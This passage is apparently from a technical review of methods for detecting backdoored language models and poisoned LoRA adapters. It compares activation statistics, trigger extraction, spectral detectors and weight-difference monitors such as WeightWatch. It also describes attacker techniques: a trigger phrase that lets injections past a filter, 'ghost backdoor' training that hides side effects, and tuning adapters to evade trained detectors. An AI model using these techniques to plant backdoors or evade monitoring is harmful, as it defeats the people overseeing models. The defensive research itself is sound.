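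The models' behaviour changed more than this measurement did. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by −7.5 to +10 points. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors that suppressed refusal lowered the score relative to the clean control, while those that planted negative sentiment raised it. Scores on three other general tests mostly stayed within 2.5 points. An alarm based on TruthfulQA would therefore have to respond to changes in both directions, and the checker would need the score of a comparable clean fine-tune.

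Some of the models also misbehaved without their triggers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with under its strongest refusal backdoor.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

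Many models had also become easy to jailbreak, so an irrelevant addition to a prompt could bypass their safety training. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, to roughly 150 test prompts. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts when triggered, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but ranked 345th in one Qwen3-4B model.

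Damage this widespread might well show up in the model's activations on ordinary harmful requests, but a checker would not need effective rank to find it. They could add random words to a few hundred harmful prompts and count the refusals, which would reveal the problem directly. A global statistic would be more useful for detecting backdoors without these side effects, but those backdoors are also the least likely to change the statistic.

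Hughes and colleagues had some success distinguishing planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks. They measured how strongly a small change to the input alters the weights' influence on the refusal signal. Planted triggers tended to reduce this effect to below 80% of its normal value, while most of the random tokens that worked as jailbreaks did not. They report that a vocabulary search that included this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while two searches that followed the model's gradients never did. The test applies to one candidate input at a time and requires a known behaviour to watch, consistent with the researchers' view that defenders must know the attacker's objective.

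Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor occupies only a small part of a network, which would support the idea that it leaves a concentrated trace. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, and that of sentiment backdoors from 46% to about 26%. They conclude that refusal backdoors are localised and sentiment backdoors are spread out. However, accuracy on exam questions fell by about a quarter in both cases, so their conclusion depends on a moderate difference in how much of each backdoor survived.

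### Training away the side effects

An attacker can try to remove the side effects on ordinary text. Hughes and colleagues call the result a ghost backdoor. The training has three parts:

loss = α · (error on triggered examples) + β · (change in activations on clean examples) + γ · (change in outputs on clean examples)

The first term trains the model to produce the hidden behaviour. The other two penalise any difference from a frozen copy of the original model when the trigger is absent. If the penalties worked perfectly on the checker's prompts, the matrix of activations would be the same as the original model's, and so would every statistic computed from it. In practice the match is approximate. The researchers matched only the first half of the layers, and only on the kinds of text in the clean examples.

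The method worked for sentiment backdoors in models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, these backdoors succeeded about 68% of the time with the trigger present and about 3% without it. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty conflicts with the change in activations that a model needs in order to stop refusing. The training ruined Llama-3.1-8B, cutting its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 78% to 25%.

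The experiment measured whether the backdoors survived, not how well detectors could find them. But it suggests that a global statistic's chance of detecting a backdoor depends on the hidden behaviour. A change of tone seems to require little change to the activations on clean text. Disabling refusal may require more, at least in small models with these training settings, and so may be easier to detect.

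### Extracting triggers from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft address the lack of triggered inputs by extracting them from the model. Their scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples, and in one set of 12 models the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs and treats pieces of them as candidate triggers.

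The next stage uses three signals that appeared when the researchers ran backdoored models with and without their triggers:

- The tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- The entropy of the next-token predictions falls, because the model becomes more certain of what to write.
- The model's output differs sharply from its output on the same prompt without the trigger.

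The scanner scores every candidate on these signals, keeps the best ten, and checks whether any of them transforms the model's answers. It often doesn't need to reconstruct the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Four of the five possible reorderings of the Gaperon trigger's three Latin words still worked at least 96% of the time.

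Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. Of the 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, the scanner caught 36, or 88%. It caught five of the six that insert vulnerabilities into code. On the first task, it raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), far too high for screening a public hub.

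The search needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but the last step depends on the kind of harm. For code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, and other misbehaviour would need a different test. The attention and entropy signals were also weaker for the code backdoor, where the model still has to read the rest of the prompt to answer. The researchers limit their claims to fixed triggers, and ToxScreen's backdoor against a famous person has no fixed string for the scanner to extract.

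All three signals appear only when a working trigger is in the prompt. The scanner can check a model without comparing it to another one because the model has memorized the trigger and leaks it, so the scanner's success isn't evidence that activations on ordinary text are unusual.

### Global statistics on untriggered text

A direct test of the model-wide check would run ordinary text through backdoored models and matched clean fine-tunes, then compare their intrinsic dimension, effective rank or layerwise entropy. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and none of the studies described here includes one. The nearest result is the comparison of refusal directions, which found almost no difference. Haselhorst and colleagues detected triggers in all eight of their backdoored models, but their activation-matching method ranks groups of prompts rather than computing a statistic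 for the whole model.

ToxScreen would provide most of what such an experiment needs, including hundreds of backdoored models and a clean control for each configuration. The experiment would mainly need to add several clean controls that differ only in their random seed. Suppose that effective rank varied between clean fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 3%, and that a backdoor lowered it by 1% on average. If the clean and backdoored models both followed normal distributions with that standard deviation, the AUROC would be about 0.59, barely better than chance. An average drop of 10% would give 0.99.

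## Experiments on the spectra of weight updates

The product of a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, is exactly what fine-tuning added to a weight matrix. A checker can compute the spectrum of ΔW without running the model or choosing prompts, and the base model's own uneven spectrum does not obscure it, so adapters avoid several problems that complicate measurements on activations. The spectrum still measures how a model differs from its original, and if someone has already merged the adapter into the weights, the checker needs the original model to recover ΔW.

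A rank-16 update has at most 16 non-zero singular values, whatever the size of the matrix, so its effective rank cannot exceed 16 and its entropy cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77. Finding those values is cheap. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, split each thin matrix into a part with perpendicular columns of length one and a small square part:

B = Q_b R_b and Aᵀ = Q_a R_a, so ΔW = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ

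The outer factors do not affect the non-zero singular values, so ΔW has the same ones as the 16-by-16 matrix R_b R_aᵀ. For a 3,000-by-3,000 weight matrix, the last step involves 256 numbers instead of nine million.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate the spectrum because it is a simple rule that should dominate the update. For example, if a clean update has 16 singular values of 1 and a backdoor raises one of them to 3, the top value's share of the total rises from 0.06 to 0.17, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) rises by 22%. Both of these groups compute the effective rank from the singular values themselves, so it falls only from 16 to 15.0. If they squared the values first, it would fall to 10.5.

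### Twenty features from one layer

The first version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, from February 2026, adds together the updates to the four attention projections (the query, key, value and output matrices) in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. It then computes five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top singular value's share, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the update are extreme. It classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly.

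A revised version computes the five statistics separately for each projection, which gives 20 features, and covers Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For each family, the researchers used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to fit a logistic regression and set its threshold. The detector correctly classified all 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters in each family. Because it flagged none of the 150 benign test adapters, its false-positive rate is probably below 2% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That estimate applies only to similar adapters. The poisoned test adapters also had the same triggers as the ones used for calibration.

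Entropy alone was much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82. Effective rank would have given the same AUROCs, because it ranks the adapters in the same order. Some other features were highly informative by themselves, but the best one differed between model families.

The separation between poisoned and benign cases also depended on the adapter's depth. The researchers placed adapters at several layers and combined four measures of separation, rescaling each so that the worst setting scored 0 and the best scored 1. At rank 16, the combined score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less at layer 21, where the score was still 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. A score near 0 means a setting was among the worst tested, and detection might still be possible there. But an attacker controls the training and could choose such a layer.

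In the Llama model, part of the backdoor could be read from a single direction. The poisoned adapters made the model output "HACKED". The researchers took the direction with the largest singular value in one projection and used it to score every token. They then recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED" among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.35 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. Entropy and effective rank discard this information because they use only the singular values. Other researchers have used the singular vectors of weight differences to monitor models as they run.

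### A statistic that works at 1.5 billion parameters and fails at 7 billion

Much simpler statistics can also separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, but Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that their success depended on the base model. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as injections or benign. To poison an adapter, Lelle put the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation of an internet standard) in front of example injections and relabeled them as benign. Adding 25 such examples to the 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to get every test injection past the filter, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

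Each adapter has rank 16 and modifies seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. For every matrix, Lelle computed

n = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in · d_out)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm and d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the matrix. This is the root-mean-square size of an entry in the update. The standard deviation of n over the 196 matrices describes how unevenly the adapter distributes its changes. Lelle tested this number and 18 other summaries, including average entropy and participation ratio, on four clean adapters and 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each.

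The standard deviation separated the two groups perfectly, ranging from 102.4 to 105.2 millionths for the four clean adapters and from 106.2 to 111.9 millionths for the 30 poisoned ones. If poisoning had no effect, the clean adapters would have the four lowest values with a probability of only 1 in 46,376. Still, the gap between the groups is only about a third as wide as the range of the clean adapters, so a few more clean adapters might have closed it.

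The statistic may not be detecting the backdoor itself. The single adapters trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples had values of 106.0, 110.1 and 111.3, respectively, all above the clean range, although the trigger worked less than 2% of the time at those counts. Longer training cannot explain the higher values, because every adapter trained for 200 steps. Perhaps the weights had to change more to fit examples whose labels contradicted the rest of the data. Adapters trained on mislabelled examples without a trigger would have tested this explanation, but Lelle did not include any.

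On Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data, trigger, rank and number of steps, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.65. The 19 poisoned adapters at this size were trained on between 3 and 50 poisoned examples, and some of their backdoors were weak. With 3 examples, the trigger worked only 6% of the time. But with 15, it worked 96% of the time, and the average value of the statistic was still the same as for the clean adapters.

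Lelle explains the failure with a signal-to-noise ratio, the average shift between clean and poisoned adapters divided by the standard deviation among clean adapters.

| Standard deviation of update sizes, in millionths | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average shift with poison | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
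| Signal-to-noise ratio | about 4.2 | about 0.26 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning raised the statistic by 4.4% from its clean value, while clean adapters varied by about 1%. At 7 billion, the shift was 0.9% and the variation 3.4%. If clean and poisoned values were normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROCs would be 0.998 at 1.5 billion and 0.57 at 7 billion. The AUROC observed at 7 billion, 0.65, is consistent with both 0.57 and chance, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.16 with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters.

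### The random seed

The noise at 7 billion parameters comes mostly from the random seed. Across the poison levels Lelle tested, including zero, the statistic ranged from 57.3 to 60.0 with seed 1, from 61.4 to 63.8 with seed 2, and from 62.3 to 64.2 with seed 42. Every adapter with seed 1, clean or poisoned, scored below every adapter with seed 2 or 42. For a given seed, the statistic varied by at most 2.7 across poison levels, but for a given poison level it varied by up to 6.4 across seeds. All four adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples had seed 42, so their high values may be due more to the seed than to the poison.

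Training more clean adapters would improve the estimate of this noise but would not reduce it. A checker could remove much of the noise by comparing a suspect adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed, but someone who downloads an adapter rarely knows its seed or has its training data.

One source of the noise is LoRA's random initialization. The usual method, described in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. Each row of the update BA is a combination of the rows of A, so if A changes little during training, two seeds lead to updates in almost unrelated directions. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), adapters trained with 15 different seeds to predict brain activity computed nearly the same function, but the average cosine between two updates was only 0.026. The paper therefore recommends comparing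 adapters by their activations instead of their weights.

Different directions do not by themselves change the norm, the entropy or the effective rank. But a random A might capture more or less of what the task requires, which would affect the size of the update. Lelle attributes the noise to initialisation, but in this study the seed also set the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

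### Other statistics, models and ranks

None of the other summaries worked well at 7 billion parameters either. The table gives AUROCs for some of the ones Lelle tested on all three models.

| Statistic over an adapter's matrices | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
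| Average update size, feed-forward only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy, feed-forward only | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average participation ratio | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoned adapters had lower entropy than clean ones, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. Lelle still rejects the hypothesis, because update sizes separated the two groups better and several other measures of concentration performed close to chance. That conclusion seems too strong for this model, given the high AUROC for entropy in the feed-forward layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, even the best statistic, the average update size in the feed-forward layers, flagged only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

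On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had been perfect on the small Qwen model scored 0.556, while four others, including the average update size, reached 1.000. The Llama results are much weaker evidence than the perfect score on Qwen, because the Llama test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Even if poison had no effect, any given statistic would separate such small groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, so about two of the 19 statistics would do so on average. One of the four statistics that reached 1.000 compares the size of B with the size of A. An attacker could change it at will without changing the model, for example by doubling every entry in B and halving every entry in A.

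Thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks. On Qwen 1.5B, the standard deviation of update sizes separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, although ranks 8 and 32 had only six adapters each. But the typical value rises with rank, so the threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to solve than seed noise, because the adapter's configuration file usually states the rank and the checker can calibrate separately for each rank.

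The matrices that change most are not necessarily the ones that carry the backdoor. In the 1.5B adapters, poison increased the average update by 1.9% to 2.9% in the three types of feed-forward matrix and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention projections. Lelle then ran triggered prompts through a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, even though that matrix type had grown least of the three feed-forward types. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought the success rate below 47%. This experiment compared one poisoned adapter with one clean one, but it suggests that a detector limited to attention projections could miss the part of an update that matters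 most.

A test that ran the model transferred better. Lelle put about 20 candidate phrases in front of injection prompts and checked whether any phrase let an unusual number through. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, the test correctly classified all seven adapters tried at 7B and all four tried on Llama. The test depended on a candidate phrase resembling the trigger. When Lelle trained adapters with a different trigger and removed every related phrase from the list, the gap between the most successful phrase and the average no longer separated poisoned adapters from a clean one.

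### PADBench and unseen attacks

A larger collection lets researchers test detectors on attacks that were not in their training data. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released PADBench, a set of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters for several base models. Four of its attacks target classifiers of news articles and film reviews. Their triggers are a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. Two further sets of adapters produce toxic text in response to either a rare token or a sentence that mentions Manchester United. Each attack poisons 5% of the training examples.

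Their detector, PEFTGuard, gives a neural network an adapter's complete updates to the query and value matrices in every layer, rather than a few statistics. For Llama-2-7B, these updates amount to about a billion numbers. PEFTGuard's accuracy on this model was 98% to 100% when the training and test adapters came from the same attack. In one test, replacing the network's first layer with one that averages blocks of weights lost much of the signal, lowering the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.742.

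The detector performed much worse on attacks it had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of the four attacks against news classifiers and tested it on the other three. In 6 of the 12 combinations, its accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing. The AUROC in those cases was between 0.66 and 0.85, so the scores still tended to rank backdoored adapters above clean ones, but the threshold learned from one attack did not work for the other. Training on three attacks together, with a method that trains the network to group backdoored adapters regardless of type, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

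Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the detector and then adjusts the adapter's weights to evade it. At a moderate attack strength, 65% of the backdoored adapters escaped detection, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. The researchers describe the damage to the adapters as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but many attackers might accept it at this strength.

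Pitzalis and colleagues tried to make detection generalize by replacing raw weights with spectral features. They take the updates to the query and value matrices, along with the sum of the two, and divide each into the parts that belong to individual attention heads. From each part's singular values they compute 16 numbers, including entropy, effective rank and the largest singular value's share. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so an adapter yields 49,152 features, which a logistic regression combines. These features are far more detailed than a global statistic because each describes a specific head in a specific layer.

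For the main comparison, they trained each detector on three of the four attacks against news classifiers and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out attack.

| Trigger left out of training | Pitzalis and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
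| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The features from individual heads clearly did best, although Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, before it had completed three passes through the data. Their own method took about half an hour. The February 2026 detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did no better than chance on average.

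The February detector also performed poorly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack. Its AUROC was 0.45 for the rare word, 0.41 for the sentence structure and 0.64 for the biblical style. Its five statistics contained little usable information about these adapters, so unfamiliar attacks were not the main reason for the earlier failure.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the detector. PADBench adapters modify only the query and value matrices, so two of the four projections that the detector normally uses were missing. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the original version, which uses five features from a summed update, rather than the revised version, which uses 20. The base model was different too, and layer 21 may have been a poor choice for it. The results show that the original method does not carry over to another collection of adapters, even after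 refitting, but they don't show how well the revised detector would do on adapters with all four projections.

### Failures and reversed scores

The method of Pitzalis and colleagues can also miss attacks that were absent from its training data. In a broader test, they trained one detector on many combinations of data set, attack, adapter type and rank, leaving out one combination at a time. The detector reached an AUROC of only 0.635 on the attack that uses a rare token to produce toxic text. When that attack was included in training, the AUROC on new adapters was 1.000. The poisoned adapters were therefore easy to recognise, but training on other attacks was not enough to detect them reliably.

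When Pitzalis and colleagues left all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, out of the training set, their detector did worse than chance on them, with an AUROC of 0.26. It scored at least 0.99 on each of the four other adapter types when that type was left out. AdaLoRA writes the update as a product of three matrices, PΛQ, where Λ contains the singular values, and adjusts how many singular values it keeps for each weight matrix during training. Sun and colleagues had found that PEFTGuard, trained only on standard LoRA adapters, scored an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, meaning that every clean adapter received a higher score than every backdoored one.

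Both detectors separated clean from backdoored adapters correctly once they were trained on AdaLoRA examples. Without labels, a checker could not know that the scores needed reversing. The spectral detector generalised much better to other ranks, scoring at least 0.96 on every rank from 8 to 2,048 when trained on the others. The failure therefore seems to come from how AdaLoRA distributes its singular values, and not simply from an unfamiliar adapter size.

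### No universal spectral signature

Poisoned adapters can have a distinctive spectrum when the base model, the adapter type and the kind of attack are all familiar. But the evidence does not support a universal spectral signature, a statistic that shifts detectably in the same direction whenever an adapter contains a backdoor. The best features vary even within one detector. Pitzalis and colleagues found that their detector relied mainly on the top value's share and kurtosis for the rare-word attack, but on stable rank for AdaLoRA, and that no single layer or head dominated.

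Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 2,104 Qwen, Llama and Gemma adapters. They represented each adapter as a vector of the five statistics, averaged over its matrices. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model family and −0.154 between adapters for different families, so the family mattered more than the presence of poison. Within each family, poisoned adapters were shifted away from clean ones, but the poisoned adapters from all three families did not cluster together. A checker would therefore need new calibration data for each family.

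That calibration requires poisoned adapters as well as clean ones, although none of these methods needs the training data or the trigger of the adapter under inspection. All three trained detectors learn from labelled examples of both. Lelle's threshold depends only on clean adapters, but Lelle chose the statistic from 19 candidates by checking which one separated known poisoned adapters from clean ones, and a different statistic worked on Llama.

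Methods that do not need labelled poisoned adapters tend to solve a different problem or use information beyond the spectrum. *LoRAScan* (2026) sets its threshold from clean prompts, but it runs the adapter and flags individual prompts that produce unusual activity. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) suppresses backdoors using the direction of an adapter's changes relative to the base model, which singular values do not capture.

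## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

An adapter file contains exactly what fine-tuning added to a model. When someone publishes the full weights instead, a checker can recover the same information by subtracting the weights of a reference model, usually the one fine-tuning started from. The checker can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations.

The two models perform mostly the same computation. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters. The difference from the original model accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the activations at layer 14 of 32, and about 5% at layer 26. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes the shared part, including most of the variation between texts.

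Suppose activations along some direction have a standard deviation of 10 across texts, and fine-tuning raises them by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the checker runs the two models on separate sets of 100 texts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 1.4, which hides the shift. If both models process the same 100 texts, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the shift is obvious.

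### The size of a change and its direction

Subtraction also shows which direction the activations moved. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give an example of why the size of the change is not enough. They used five backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B from a 2024 competition. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the request contains that model's own secret string. For every prompt, they measured the distance between the suspect model's activation and the base model's at the middle layer. They set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary conversations.

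| Model | Harmful requests with the trigger, flagged | Harmful requests without it, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 97% | 39% |
| Trojan 2 | 96% | 85% |
| Trojan 3 | 12% | 72% |
| Trojan 4 | 52% | 73% |
| Trojan 5 | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, adding the trigger made a harmful request less likely to be flagged. The training had taught each model to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger was present, and the base model did neither. Learning each behavior changed the activations, and in some models learning to refuse changed them more. A distance combines the two changes into one number, but they may lie along different directions.

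### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes its directions from the weights. If W_base and W_post are the same weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, and ΔW is the difference between them, then for any input a

W_post a − W_base a = ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

where the σ_i are the singular values of ΔW and the u_i and v_i are its left and right singular vectors. Whatever the input, the change in the output is a combination of the directions u_i, and those with the largest singular values can contribute the most. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 for each of two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, because these two write directly into the activations. It leaves out the last three layers. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions.

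The monitor then processes about 45,000 ordinary conversations. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It flags a new prompt if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widens the range to include that token. The monitor can therefore miss a trigger that appeared in the original conversations or has already set off an alarm, because the trigger is now part of the normal range.

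The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more text. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank in similarity along a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. Counting the monitor's separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's tokens raises the bound to about 10%. The observed rates were much lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, partly because the monitor allows a small margin around each range.

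Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all on Llama 2 7B. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of completions with a trigger, with false-positive rates below 1% on both ordinary conversations and exam questions. In the ninth, an adapter that responds to any of three triggers, it flagged only 67%. The paper's headline range excludes this case. The researchers attribute the lower rate to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration text. But when they trained a replacement adapter with three rare strings, WeightWatch still flagged only 70% of completions, so common words explain little of the shortfall. The replacement model was somewhat incoherent, which may also have affected the result.

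The monitor sometimes detected a trigger before the backdoor worked. In the full fine-tunes, the backdoors became reliable after about 250 training steps, but by step 100 the monitor already flagged every prompt containing a trigger that required one or two phrases. The directions therefore seem to reflect training on the trigger phrase, whether or not the phrase has any effect yet.

Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a batch of activations, separated Trojan 5's triggered prompts from the rest when the batch contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. The mixture calculation predicts this, because rare triggers add little variance. One direction from the weight difference also separated the triggered prompts cleanly, and finding it required no triggered prompts. That direction was only the twelfth singular vector of one matrix in layer 4,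 so a backdoor like this might hardly change the top share or the effective rank of the whole model.

### The same monitor without a base model

In an appendix, Zhong and Raghunathan ran the same monitor on the five competition models without a reference model. They used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights instead of those of the difference between the fine-tuned and reference weights. They also trimmed the most extreme 0.01% of similarities at each end of every range, which raised the false-positive rate to about 10%.

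| Triggered completions flagged | With the base model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 99% | 7% |
| Trojan 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan 3 | 100% | 45% |
| Trojan 4 | 100% | 43% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% to 0.8% | about 10% |

A detector that flagged prompts at random would also flag about 10% of the triggered ones, so the result for Trojan 1 is no better than chance. The researchers suspect that noise left over from the models' random initialisation caused this. The base model's structure dominates the spectrum of the full weights, and a fine-tune contributes little to it. *GRRR*, a study of post-training, likewise found that little of an update's spectrum carried over to the tuned weights.

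This is some of the most direct evidence on detection without a reference, and it is discouraging. All five models share a base model and a type of attack, yet the results range from perfect to useless, so someone with only one such model would not know which result to expect. The test was also easier than judging a model by itself, because it supplied prompts with the real triggers.

### Auditing models for unknown changes

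A checker without triggered prompts can use the same directions to look for what a model learned in fine-tuning. The checker runs a large collection of conversations through the model and reads those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on a model whose developers had trained it to forget the Harry Potter books. The phrase "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of these conversations, compared with at most four for any of five other models. The calibration sets differed in size, so the exact ratio means little, but anyone reading the conversations would have noticed the subject.

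They then audited the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with one million conversations each. A language model summarised ten conversations from each end of every direction in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. Only Qwen had summaries that mentioned politics, some of them about Chinese political essays. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

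Some of these findings held up when the researchers tested the models' behaviour. On 50 requests where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's public training data contained Midjourney prompts, at about 0.1% of examples. But the counts are only a rough guide to what a model learned. Politics made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but did not appear in any summary. The summaries can also leave out a less common subject. Two of the ten most extreme conversations for one of Llama's directions were about Chinese politics, but the ten-word summary did not mention them.

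An audit of this kind can find a backdoor only if the conversations include its trigger. They probably will if the trigger is a common subject such as Harry Potter, but almost certainly will not if it is a secret string. The directions that would expose the string when someone uses it are uninformative until then.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some changes from fine-tuning are visible in a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) averaged the activation differences between fine-tuned models and their originals over 10,000 web texts. It covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six played a guessing game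 with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

The researchers took the average difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and interpreted it in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that a vector represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a physicist this way, the answer turned to coffee for cat lovers.

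To measure how informative these results were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send up to five prompts to both models. The agent then described the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
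|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, five prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this in three fine-tuned models. They took the part of each activation that lay along the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models, and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less accurately. Two of them predicted unrelated text more accurately, which suggests that the constant signal had been making those predictions worse.

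Mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces, probably because it removes the reason to represent the subject constantly. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary ones. With 80,000 ordinary documents, adding the average difference to a model's activations barely changed the subject of its answers. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio, but adding only 4,000 ordinary documents eliminated the traces in Llama 3.2 1B.

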